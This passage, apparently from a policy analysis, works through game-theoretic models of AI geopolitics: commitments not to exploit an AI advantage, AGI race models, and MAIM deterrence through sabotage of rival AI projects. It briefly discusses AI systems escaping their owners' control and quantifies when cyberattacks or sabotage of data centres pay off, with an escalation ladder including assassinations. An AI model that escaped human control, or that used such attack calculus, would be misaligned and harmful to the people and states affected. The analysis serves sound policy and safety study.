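It is hard to find a penalty that large. The usual one is damage to a leader's reputation at home and abroad. But American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seems to gain from it. Other governments can normally retaliate in later dealings, but a country with a decisive advantage might no longer need their cooperation. A penalty that looks heavy now may look trivial to a state that has become far stronger, which Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem. If AI made the American economy ten times larger,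 for example, a penalty equal to a tenth of today's national income would be only a hundredth of the new income.

A state could try to prove its good intentions by spending money that it can't recover. Such sunk costs can convince others that a state will fight, but they can't prove good intentions here, because an aggressive government would spend any sum that a restrained one would. A restrained government would spend up to 20 to prevent a war in which it would lose 20. An aggressive one would spend up to 320, because it would avoid the war and also gain 300 from domination. Installment costs, which the state pays later whatever it does, fail for the same reason.

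An exception arises if an aggressive government fears leaving its advantage unused more than it fears war, perhaps because the rival could catch up. With a penalty of at least 320, it would refuse to make the promise, which would reveal its intentions and lead the rival to attack. Honest signalling in this case therefore protects only a restrained government.

Patell and Guest consider reducible costs more promising. A state incurs these costs at the start and recovers them if it keeps its word. For example, the United States could place a large stock of AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Unlike a reputation, the chips would keep their value even if no voter or foreign government cared about the promise. But the loss of the chips would have to outweigh the gain from domination, and a country powerful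 enough to dominate its rival might also be able to take the chips back by force.

Even a sufficient penalty would not solve what Patell and Guest call the type-shift problem. A restrained government may become aggressive after an election or when it has overwhelming power, and the penalty might not deter the new leaders. Let q be the chance that the United States ends up exploiting its advantage. The rival does better to stay at peace only if qV_B is no more than c, so q can be at most c/V_B, which is 20 per cent here. If a restrained government had a 5 per cent chance of turning aggressive each year, the cumulative risk would pass that limit in the fifth year.

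The surest remedy would be a foreclosure guarantee, which would make exploitation impossible. It would either remove dangerous capabilities from AI systems or make the systems refuse to help attack another country, even if their own government ordered it. The guarantee wouldn't depend on a penalty large enough to outweigh the temptation, and it would still hold after a change of government.

Nobody currently knows how to provide such a guarantee. Developers can't reliably make AI systems refuse particular requests, and a rival would need proof both that the known systems were safe and that no secret ones existed. A system that refused to design weapons might still make scientific discoveries that led to them, or help build a successor without the same limits. Patell and Guest also discuss weapons that fire only in response to an attack. Either side might try to fool the weapons' sensors,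 so a simpler limit, such as a missile that disables itself when it enters certain airspace, may be easier to agree on.

More ordinary measures include regular diplomacy, more congressional control over the use of force, and commitments to sovereignty in the documents that set out how AI systems should behave. Patell and Guest don't expect any one of these to be enough, although several together might be. Some could backfire. For example, new rules for AI-derived weapons might lead a rival to think such weapons were close.

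Reassuring a rival is much easier if it is unsure whether the United States will gain a decisive advantage. Suppose the rival sees an 80 per cent chance that the United States would exploit such an advantage. If the rival is certain that the United States will gain one, reassurance has to bring that figure down to 20 per cent. But if it sees only a 50 per cent chance that the advantage is possible, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would reach it if so, the overall risk is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 24 per cent. Reducing the 80 per cent figure to about 67 is then enough to bring the overall risk down to 20 per cent. A weak signal, such as consistent diplomacy, might achieve that. The promise not to exploit the advantage may also need to last only until the rival catches up.

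The game probably overstates how tempting preventive war is for the rival, because such a war always succeeds in it. If war had only an even chance of stopping the American project, the rival would weigh the losses from fighting against half the benefit. It would then do better to stay at peace as long as the risk of exploitation was below 40 per cent, twice the original limit.

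## Models of the race to AGI: holding back or accelerating

A state that fears its rival's AI programme can speed up its own, which is less drastic than going to war. In the models below, escalation means faster and riskier AI development. Accelerating improves a state's chance of coming first, but it also raises the chance that one of the states builds an AI system it can't control, which would endanger both.

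### The first model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out the model on which the later ones are based. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each other team, where e measures the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to all of them.

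Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se, where e is the teams' enmity. But it also raises the risk of disaster by ε in the one case in n, where n is the number of teams, in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss are equal when s = μ/(en). If μ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so disaster is as likely as success. With five teams, the risk is 80 per cent. If μ is still 1 but two teams have an enmity of 0.5, they take full precautions and the risk disappears.

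In this model, the risk rises from 50 to 67 per cent if the two hostile teams can see each other's capability, because a team cuts safety to stay ahead when its competitor is close behind.

Enmity can't exceed 1, so losing is never worse than disaster. When enmity is 1, the two are equally bad, as Aarne and Petrie assumed of defeat and catastrophe.

### Weighing the prize against the risk

In the model by Abraham and colleagues, two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace, and exactly one of them develops AGI. That country gets A, and the other gets a smaller amount, B, from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of developing AGI. If only one accelerates, the slower country still develops it with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c because of the added risk of misuse,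 loss of control or war between great powers.

With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, the payoffs for three values of c are:

| One state's payoff | Formula | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | (A + B)/2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates alone | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 6.6 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| Both accelerate | (A + B)/2 − c | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| It holds back alone | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 3.4 | 2.4 | 0.4 |

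Against a rival that holds back, accelerating changes a state's payoff by (1 − x)A + xB − c − (A + B)/2. This simplifies to g − c, where

g = (0.5 − x)(A − B).

Here g is the improvement in a state's odds multiplied by the difference in payoff between coming first and second, or 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. If the rival is already accelerating, the state incurs c whatever it does, so accelerating gains it g with no additional loss.

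If g is greater than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is greater, it is an assurance game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. Mutual acceleration is an equilibrium in both games.

The value of winning matters less than participants in the public debate suggest. In the example, winning is worth 8 more than losing, yet a risk that lowers the payoff by only 2 is enough to take the countries out of the prisoner's dilemma, because acceleration raises the chance of winning only from 50 to 70 per cent. Anyone who argues for racing therefore has to show that winning is valuable and that accelerating raises the chance of winning enough to justify the risk.

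RAND's analysis of the single-round game stops at this dividing line. Its payoffs also imply how sure a state must be of its rival before it holds back. Putting them into the general formula for required confidence gives

r* = g / [(c − g) + g] = g/c.

The model implies, though Abraham and colleagues don't say so, that a state needs to be 80 per cent sure its rival is holding back before holding back itself if c is 2, but only 40 per cent sure if c is 4. A government can therefore fully accept that acceleration is dangerous, be 75 per cent confident that its rival is holding back, and still be right to accelerate if c is 2. This is a good reason for their emphasis on verification, which would let each side show that it is keeping to the slower pace.

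Both countries have the same payoffs in the model. If their payoffs differ, one country's incentive to accelerate can be enough to make both accelerate. Suppose that c is 1 and that China values second place at 8 because it cares most about using AI across its economy, while the United States still values it at 2. China's g is then 0.4, so it would hold back if the United States did. But the United States' g is 1.6, so it accelerates whatever China does, and China's best reply is to accelerate too. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that the two countries' priorities may differ in roughly this way.

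### When AGI could arrive in any round

Governments revise their plans as the technology develops, so Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose anew in every round. In each round, AGI arrives with probability h and the game ends with the payoffs above. Otherwise, each country collects an interim return, such as the profits from better but still limited AI, and the game continues. A country's interim return is I_Q when both hold back, I_T when it accelerates alone and I_P when both accelerate.

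If each country has to pick one speed and keep to it until AGI arrives, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when

h(g − c) < (1 − h)(I_Q − I_T).

Interim returns can reverse the single-round result in either direction. Suppose h is 0.1, so a country can expect nine rounds of interim returns before AGI arrives. With c at 2, restraint was stable in the single round by a margin of 0.4. If accelerating alone brings in an extra 0.05 each round, the total of 0.45 exceeds that margin and the country accelerates. Abraham and colleagues list a low chance of AGI in each round as one of the things that help cooperation. That is true only if developing slowly also brings higher returns in the meantime. If faster development produces better products before AGI arrives, a low chance of AGI in each round makes restraint harder.

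Restraint does much better if the countries can respond to each other. Suppose that both hold back until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. The condition becomes

c + [(1 − h)/h](I_Q − I_P) > hg + (1 − h)(I_T − I_P).

If the interim returns are all equal, this condition simplifies to c > hg. The single-round game was a prisoner's dilemma at c = 1, but in the repeated game c only has to exceed 0.16. This is because a country that starts accelerating gets better odds for one round, in which AGI will probably not arrive, and then faces an accelerating rival for the rest of the game.

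By the same arithmetic, restraint depends on how quickly the rival detects the change. If detection takes n rounds, hg becomes [1 − (1 − h)ⁿ]g. Restraint holds with a delay of up to nine rounds but fails at ten.

Even this overstates the case for restraint, because real developers keep what they build during a head start and the model leaves this out. In the model, once both countries are accelerating, each again has an even chance of winning, no matter how long one of them accelerated alone.

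### Four worlds

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Edward Roussel and colleagues, most of them at KU Leuven in Belgium, uses four quantities to model the choice between racing towards superintelligence and pausing:

- **Δ**, the capability gap, is the leading state's advantage.
- **W**, the winner's advantage, sets the value of a safe loss at 1 − W, where a safe win is worth 1.
- **C** is the cost of catastrophe, on the same scale.
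- **σ** (sigma) is noise. The larger it is, the less capability and speed determine who wins.

If the winner raced, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. If it paused and won anyway, there is none.

If two equally capable states both pause, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, each has an even chance of a safe win, so pausing is worth 0.5. A state that races against a pausing rival wins 82 per cent of the time, which is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), so racing is worse than pausing if C exceeds about 1.6. If the rival races, a pausing state's chance of winning drops to 18 per cent, and pausing is the better choice only if C exceeds about 8.9.

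A state with a C of 1.6 is indifferent between certain but safe defeat and a standard gamble with a 62 per cent chance of supremacy and a 38 per cent chance of catastrophe. Any government that would refuse that gamble has a C above 1.6, the first threshold. At a C of 8.9, the highest chance of catastrophe a state would accept is 10 per cent.

Lowering the winner's advantage or raising the noise reduces both thresholds:

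| Two equal states | Pausing beside a pausing rival pays if C exceeds | Pausing beside a racing rival pays if C exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

The thresholds divide the possibilities into four "worlds". In Preemption, which involves no attack, the only equilibrium is for both states to race. Trust has two equilibria, one where both race and one where both pause, as in an assurance game. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the weaker state races to overtake it.

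With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the paper's formulas give these ranges for C:

| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Preemption | Subversion | Trust | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | Below 1.6 | Never | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| 73 per cent | Below 2.8 | Never | 2.8 to 4.3 | Above 4.3 |
| 88 per cent | Below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6 | Never | Above 3.6 |

A modest lead can prevent a pause that would be possible between equal states. When C is 2, two equal states may both pause. But if one has a 73 per cent chance of winning, the other races whatever the leader does, because cutting corners raises its chance of winning against a pausing leader from 27 to 62 per cent. The leader then races as well. Under the paper's formulas, the range in which a race is the only outcome is wider with a modest lead than with equal states, despite the paper's claim that the temptation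 to cut corners is greatest when the states are evenly matched.

When the lead is large, by contrast, the leader is safe enough to pause even if its rival keeps racing. If C is above 3.6, the weaker state stops racing too.

The paper describes σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, and concludes that such doubt favours a pause. This description doesn't match the formula, in which the two states' chances of winning always add up to 1, so one of them always builds superintelligence. For equal states, a larger σ makes corner-cutting less effective. At σ = 0.2, a state that races against a pausing rival wins 68 per cent of the time instead of 82. Real doubt about feasibility would reduce the gains from racing and the danger of catastrophe in the same proportion, leaving the thresholds unchanged.

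Roussel and colleagues base the 15 per cent figure on surveys of AI researchers, including the one from which Aarne and Petrie took 10 per cent. In the formula, it determines both how dangerous racing is and how much speed a racing state gains. Raising it to 30 per cent therefore lowers the threshold for equal states from 1.6 to 0.6 when the rival pauses, but raises it from 8.9 to 21 when the rival races.

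The paper argues that governments are setting C higher than before, citing open letters, polls such as a 2023 survey in which 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction, and the safety institutes that governments founded after the Bletchley Park summit. This evidence shows worry, which could reflect a higher estimate of the probability of catastrophe as easily as a higher estimate of its cost. It also does not show how W has changed, and W may have been rising too. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay on the same model from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, concedes that investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still think racing is worth the risk.

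### Why the models disagree about restraint

When a rival accelerates, holding back is never the best choice in the RAND model, however great the danger, but it is in the Leuven model if C is high enough. The results differ because the models use different assumptions about a state that holds back alone.

In RAND's version, one country accelerating is enough to impose the whole of c on both, even if the careful country reaches AGI first. A second accelerator adds no risk. A country that holds back while the other accelerates therefore lowers its chance of winning without becoming any safer, so mutual acceleration is always an equilibrium.

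In the Leuven version, the danger depends on who wins. With σ at 0.1, a state that pauses while its rival races still has an 18 per cent chance of winning safely, which cuts the overall risk of catastrophe from 15 to 12 per cent. With σ at 0.2, the risk falls to 10 per cent. If catastrophe is bad enough, this reduction outweighs the lost chance of winning.

Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their result could change if catastrophe became more likely when a second country accelerated. If the expected loss doubled from c to 2c, for example, accelerating would bring a country a gain of g and an additional expected loss of c, whatever its rival did. With c greater than g, each country would hold back even if it did not trust the other to do the same.

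Which assumption is better depends on where the danger comes from. If the first superintelligence determines the outcome, good or bad, it matters most who builds it and how carefully, as in the Leuven model. If any reckless project can cause a catastrophe, whether or not it finishes first, RAND's assumption fits better. Roussel and colleagues admit that a state that has lost the race might go on to build its own system, which would weaken the case for one state to pause alone.

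Oddly, in both models one state eventually wins even when both hold back. A "pause" in the Leuven formulas means careful development, and when W is 1 it ends in one state's supremacy, as a race does. Neither model assigns a value to a world in which nobody builds the technology.

### Which game is it?

Both models allow for either game, depending on the numbers. Much of the public argument insists on one of them. (Root's prisoner's dilemma concerns sabotage, so it doesn't settle the question.)

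Aschenbrenner, in his 2024 essay on the coming decade of AI, argued that any arms control arrangement for superintelligence would be "extremely unstable" because each side would be too tempted to break out. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, warned that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses the same view as a formula, in which each state's security equals its own capability minus ψ times its rival's capability, and ψ measures the strength of the rivalry. In this model, time spent on safety slows a state down, so each state spends as little time on it as it can.

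Racing is always the better choice under this formula, because it has no term for catastrophe. It produces a prisoner's dilemma only if ψ is above 1. Suppose that racing brings a state a capability of 2, restraint brings a capability of 1, and ψ is 0.5. Mutual restraint is then worth 0.5 to each state and mutual racing is worth 1, so both prefer to race, which game theorists call Deadlock. Anyone arguing that the race is a trap has to include the risk of catastrophe in the payoffs, and then ask whether that risk would also deter a state from racing while its rival holds back.

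*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game whose classification depends on whether payoffs are counted per round or over the whole race. In each round, players earn 2 each if both are unsafe and 1 each if both are safe, which is Deadlock. Over the whole race, safe play by both is worth 59 to each, while unsafe play by both is worth 68 multiplied by the chance of avoiding the accumulated risk. Mutual safety is therefore better once that risk passes about 13 per cent, although the unsafe choice still earns more in every round.

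A more careful defence of racing comes from the commentator Hunter Ash, who argues that deterrence fails for AGI unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". A state can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but in Ash's view, building AGI and using it are the same act, and the loser has no chance to retaliate. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post from 2026, answers with a model in which mutual restraint means that nobody builds anything. Restraint is worth 0, winning is worth W, and losing is as bad as winning is good. Let D be the size of the loss from doom and d its probability. Building alone is then worth (1 − d)W − dD. This is negative, and the game is an assurance game, if

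d > W / (W + D).

Ash's threshold of 50 per cent is right only if doom is exactly as bad as victory is good. If doom is nine times as bad as victory is good, the threshold is 10 per cent.

The post adds, correctly, that the fear of losing can never turn this assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma. But the more a state fears losing, the surer it must be of its rival's restraint before holding back. With W = 1, D = 9 and d = 0.2, a state must be 44 per cent sure that its rival won't build if losing is worth −1, and 71 per cent sure if losing is worth −5. Ash's worry about a rival that builds in secret therefore still holds as an argument about verification.

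Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, try to turn the case for racing against itself. They grant that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and care above all about survival. From this they derive three dangers:

- **War.** A rival that sees the advantage coming has reason to attack. If it can steal the technology instead, the leader's effort is wasted.
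- **Loss of control.** A system able to defeat any army could also defeat its owner's. A decisive advantage probably requires very rapid progress, which leaves little time to develop controls.
- **Concentrated power.** Whoever controlled the system could dominate their own country too, so an American victory might end the democracy it was meant to protect.

They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game. In their illustrative payoffs, a state gets 10 if both states hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is more than about 11 per cent. This fits their claim that verification could be far from perfect and still be enough.

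One of the paper's own examples is much less reassuring. The United States believes that if it builds a superintelligence, it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also believes that if it doesn't build one, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will, which it regards as equally bad, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would hold back too. The difference between the 11 and 90 per cent thresholds comes from how much worse a race is than defeat, which the three dangers alone don't determine.

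Katzke and Futerman make a stronger case about how to build confidence. They doubt that any promise could change the payoffs when survival is at stake, so they rely on inspection. States often reject arms control because inspectors would see too much, but a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that satellites can spot from outside. They note that this advantage would shrink if developers learned to spread training across many sites or train with far less computing power.

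In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the prisoner's dilemma that they attribute to supporters of racing and revise it one argument at a time:

| Argument added | Both hold back | Racing alone | Both race | Holding back alone | Required confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | None is high enough |
| A race is very dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | None is high enough |
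| The winner may not dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Certainty |
| Cooperation brings its own benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |

They ask readers to take only the order of the numbers seriously. They say that racing is no longer dominant after the third row, but the last column, calculated from their figures, shows that it is still at least as good as restraint whatever the rival does. Only the benefits of cooperation, such as joint safety research and enforceable rules, produce an assurance game, so the argument depends on that step. A critic who thinks the United States and China can't cooperate on such things could accept the first two arguments and still favour racing.

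Their second row, on the other hand, is more favorable to racing alone than it needs to be. It lowers the payoff only when both states race, although a single reckless developer could also lose control of its system. In RAND's model, the prisoner's dilemma ends precisely because accelerating alone lowers a state's payoff.

They doubt that the winner would dominate. A decisive advantage may require a long lead, but spies can steal a trained model and rivals can learn from its public outputs. Explosive self-improvement might produce a long lead, but it would also make losing control of the AI more likely, and if that happened, no state would have the advantage.

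Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race whatever happens. They think that case is unrealistic, and in 2025 they judged that no AGI race was yet under way, citing low government investment and the free movement of researchers. They worry that a state that races leads its rival to expect racing. Each state then becomes less confident that restraint is safe, and the belief that a race is inevitable can become self-fulfilling.

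Competitors may race even when they expect a net loss from it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. (This is Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, not the Bruce who wrote *The War Trap*.) Above a critical market size, the firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. The same can happen with the RAND payoffs. If c is 7, each country gets −1 when both accelerate, but a country that drops out alone gets −2.6.

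### When rivals can watch each other

Most of these disputes concern a single choice, but *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two developers adjust their speed continuously and keep whatever lead they build. The developers are firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might apply to the United States and China. Safety research advances at a fixed speed v, which is slower than a developer's top speed. Disaster becomes possible when the more capable developer gets ahead of safety research, and the risk doesn't fall as that gap widens. Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

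The result depends on λ, a measure of the risk that a developer runs by racing from the point where safety has kept up:

- If λ is below (1 − v)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a pace that safety can match.
- If λ lies between that and (1 − v)α, racing and keeping pace with safety are both equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − v)α, keeping pace is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and v = 0.5, the dividing lines are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up to v = 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller risk is enough to support restraint. The third case, which has no counterpart in RAND's model, arises because the risk depends on the most advanced system. A leader that slows down therefore makes both firms safer for a while, even if its rival keeps racing.

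These results assume that each firm can see the other's progress, but developers have internal models that outsiders haven't seen. When Fudenberg and Koh add a delay before new capabilities become visible, a firm can race in secret and keep the lead it builds. In the middle case, restraint then survives only if the delay is short enough. With the values above (a discount rate of 3 and a constant λ of 0.9), their formulas give a maximum delay of about 0.6 of the time a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability.

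Armstrong and colleagues found that information made a race more dangerous, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model it makes restraint easier. The two results are compatible because Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose only once, so knowing that a competitor is close can only tempt them to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they see, so a firm has less to gain from breaking away if it expects its rival to notice. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside AI companies could shorten the delay before rivals notice by tracking models before release.

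## Attacking a rival's AI project

A state that is falling behind in AI can try to catch up, or it can attack the leader's project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which the prospect of such attacks is meant to stop any state from making a bid for dominance. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

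### What the threatened state compares

The argument starts with a state watching a rival approach superintelligence. The rival could dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the system, and the system itself could threaten everyone if it doesn't. Waiting is therefore dangerous, while sabotage is fairly easy because the most advanced projects depend on huge data centres that are hard to hide. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* suggests that the United States might threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres, that Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin might do the same to American ones, and that each state might then give up its bid for supremacy.

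The threatened state's decision fits the earlier formula for the threshold probability, p*. Let B be the value of a continued balance of power, D the value of domination or disaster, and m the chance that the leader's project ends in D if nobody interferes. Waiting is worth Q = (1 − m)B + mD. Suppose that successful sabotage restores the balance, that a failed attempt changes nothing, and that either one costs k in retaliation and wider conflict. Sabotage then pays if its chance of success is above

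p* = k / (B − Q) = k / [m(B − D)].

Take the values used earlier, 70 for the present balance and 20 for domination by a rival. If m is 0.8, waiting is worth 30, so successful sabotage gains 40 before costs. With invented costs for three kinds of attack, the thresholds are:

| Attack | Cost, k | p* if m = 0.8 | p* if m = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert cyberattack | 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Physical sabotage that the victim can trace | 15 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
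| Missile strike | 45 | No chance is high enough | No chance is high enough |

The argument is much stronger for cheap, deniable attacks than for missiles, unless a state treats being dominated as infinitely bad. In that case, any attack with some chance of success would be worthwhile.

The formula assumes that a successful attack reduces m to zero, which may overstate the attacker's gain. Victims can rebuild, so sabotage may only delay them. If a successful attack reduced m from 0.8 to only 0.6, the attacker would gain 10 rather than 40. The cyberattack would then need a 20 per cent chance of success to be worthwhile, and the traceable sabotage wouldn't be worthwhile even if it were certain to succeed.

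### What the leader compares

For deterrence to work, the leader must also prefer to hold back. Suppose that sole possession of superintelligence is worth 100 to the leader and the present balance is worth 60. A leader that races and suffers a successful attack ends up with 60 − c, where c covers the wasted investment and any other damage. Racing is worth p(60 − c) + (1 − p) × 100, so holding back is better only if

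c > 40(1 − p) / p.

If sabotage has a 60 per cent chance of working, c must be more than about 27. If c is zero, the leader loses nothing by trying.

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) in effect object that c is close to zero. They argue that a state suffers much the same harm, "loss of the program", whether it halts its own project or loses it to sabotage.

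Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the threat of attack would be useful even against a state determined to race. That state would have to spend heavily on protecting its sites, which would leave less for research. Its rivals could push it towards safer methods by threatening the riskiest ones most severely. If it kept going after several minor attacks, its rivals would know its intentions. These arguments mostly defend MAIM as a way to slow and steer a race, and don't show that the leader would give up, although Hendrycks and Khoja also doubt that any state would press on if it expected its rivals to respond this way.

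The comparison with nuclear weapons helps explain the disagreement. A state that launches a nuclear attack risks losing its cities. If c were 1,000 instead of 27, a 4 per cent chance of that loss would be enough to deter the leader in the example. Sabotage mainly threatens the project itself, so it deters only if it is likely to work.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, add that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, its source is clear, and the victim can still hit back, none of which is assured with attacks on AI. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation or on knowing who carried out an attack. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, which aim to disable a dangerous project before it succeeds. That answers the point about retaliation, but MAIM then depends even more on the sabotage succeeding.

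### Three premises and their odds

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the argument into three premises and says how confident he is in each. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) He treats the United States as the leader and China as the threatened state, though he thinks Russia might have more reason to attack because it can't otherwise compete in AI.

| Premise | Delaney's credence | A reason to believe it | A reason to doubt it |
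|---|---|---|---|
| China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone has superintelligence | 70% | Automated AI research could turn a small lead into a decisive one | Nuclear deterrence would be very hard to overcome |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% | States take large risks to protect their sovereignty | China may fear escalation, or expect to catch up |
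| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% | Americans care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance | Leaders may think China is bluffing, or fear looking weak |

He uses "near-total disempowerment" to mean that the Communist Party has lost power or that China is no longer a great power. Multiplying the three figures gives about 25 per cent, which he describes as the chance that these dynamics will slow AI development by at least six months. But by his definitions, the first two premises are enough for a delay of that length, and their product is 42 per cent. The 25 per cent figure is the chance that the United States also backs down.

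All three premises are disputed. Against the first, Wildeford and Delaney point out that China was only about six months behind and could probably steal an American model. A commenter on their article who defends MAIM accepts that the capability gap is what matters, and argues that theft can itself be sabotage because it narrows the gap. Hendrycks and Khoja expect automated research to open a large gap quickly. Delaney notes that many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, so they might see the danger too late.

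The second premise depends partly on the third. China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate, and the United States said in its 2018 nuclear policy review that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China could try to limit this risk by escalating in steps. The steps on Delaney's escalation ladder are cyberattacks, covert sabotage of power and communications, assassinations of researchers, conventional missile strikes and nuclear attacks, in that order. He thinks each step is less likely than the one before.

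According to TechRadar, Stokes of CNAS recommends a similar order to the United States in case China reaches AGI first. This is a think tank's proposal, not American policy.

China might also offer to limit its own AI development, which would make it easier for the United States to back down. Delaney expects the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own.

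### Means, intelligence and thresholds

Michael Mazarr, one of the RAND critics, restates their main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, so the basic threat isn't credible.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states can already sabotage the most advanced projects. Their data centres are too large and give off too much heat to be easily built underground, security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would slow the developer.

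The two sides are partly discussing different aims. Crippling a country's whole AI industry might require hundreds of strikes, but delaying the one project closest to superintelligence might require only a few. A few strikes would be less likely to suffice if developers spread each training run over many sites or moved to hardened ones.

Recent attacks show that ordinary data centres are vulnerable when they are within range of a hostile state's drones. On 1 March 2026, drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from another strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Millennium Post's *Future of Warfare*. The next morning, millions of people in Dubai and Abu Dhabi couldn't pay for a taxi or check their bank balance on their phones. But Iran's Revolutionary Guards, who claimed responsibility, said they struck the centres for supporting enemy military and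 intelligence work, so they were not trying to stop anyone from building AGI. Tom's Hardware's *Iran threatens to attack AI data centers* notes that Iran can't reach American soil by the same methods.

Cyberattacks are a more plausible way to reach a distant nuclear power. But Wildeford and Delaney doubt that cyberattacks alone would stop AI development, because the victim could move its training elsewhere.

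The RAND critics also object that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. They expect each side to watch the other with near-paranoia, in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that MAIM relies on observing a rival's progress, and that this is harder than its proponents acknowledge.

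Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They propose to improve visibility by verifying where chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres. They are right about the source of the uncertainty, but a policy of sabotage adds the danger that a state will act on a false alarm.

Suppose that one foreign project in ten really would end in domination, and that an intelligence service raises the alarm for 80 per cent of dangerous projects and 20 per cent of harmless ones. Only 31 per cent of its alarms would be correct, so m would be 0.31 after an alarm, and traceable sabotage would need a 98 per cent chance of working to be justified. If the service raised the alarm for only 5 per cent of harmless projects, m would be 0.64 after an alarm and sabotage would need only a 47 per cent chance. Better intelligence would prevent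 many mistaken attacks, but it would also make a state more willing to act on the remaining alarms. The covert cyberattack has such small downsides that a 13 per cent chance of success would justify it even with the poorer intelligence, although more than two-thirds of the targets would be harmless.

The critics also see no clear threshold at which to attack. The leading state could add computing power gradually, without giving its rival an obvious moment to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help and build their own successors. They add that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that they might answer a severe cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how severe it would have to be. Delaney gives the example of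 Russian pilots near NATO territory, who are more cautious than they would be if they knew that nobody would ever shoot.

In the example, if traceable sabotage has a 60 per cent chance of working, it is worthwhile once m passes 0.5, whether m got there in one jump or in fifty small steps. Gradual progress instead protects the leader because a state that can still attack next month loses little by waiting for better evidence. It can put off the decision until the last moment at which sabotage would still work.

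The speed of a recursion therefore matters. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that it could take days or weeks, too little time for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years. If Abecassis is right, a state that wanted to be sure of stopping the leader would have to attack earlier, on weaker evidence. Mazarr adds that the leader has an incentive to hurry, since a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could prevent the attack.

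### Root's sequence of games

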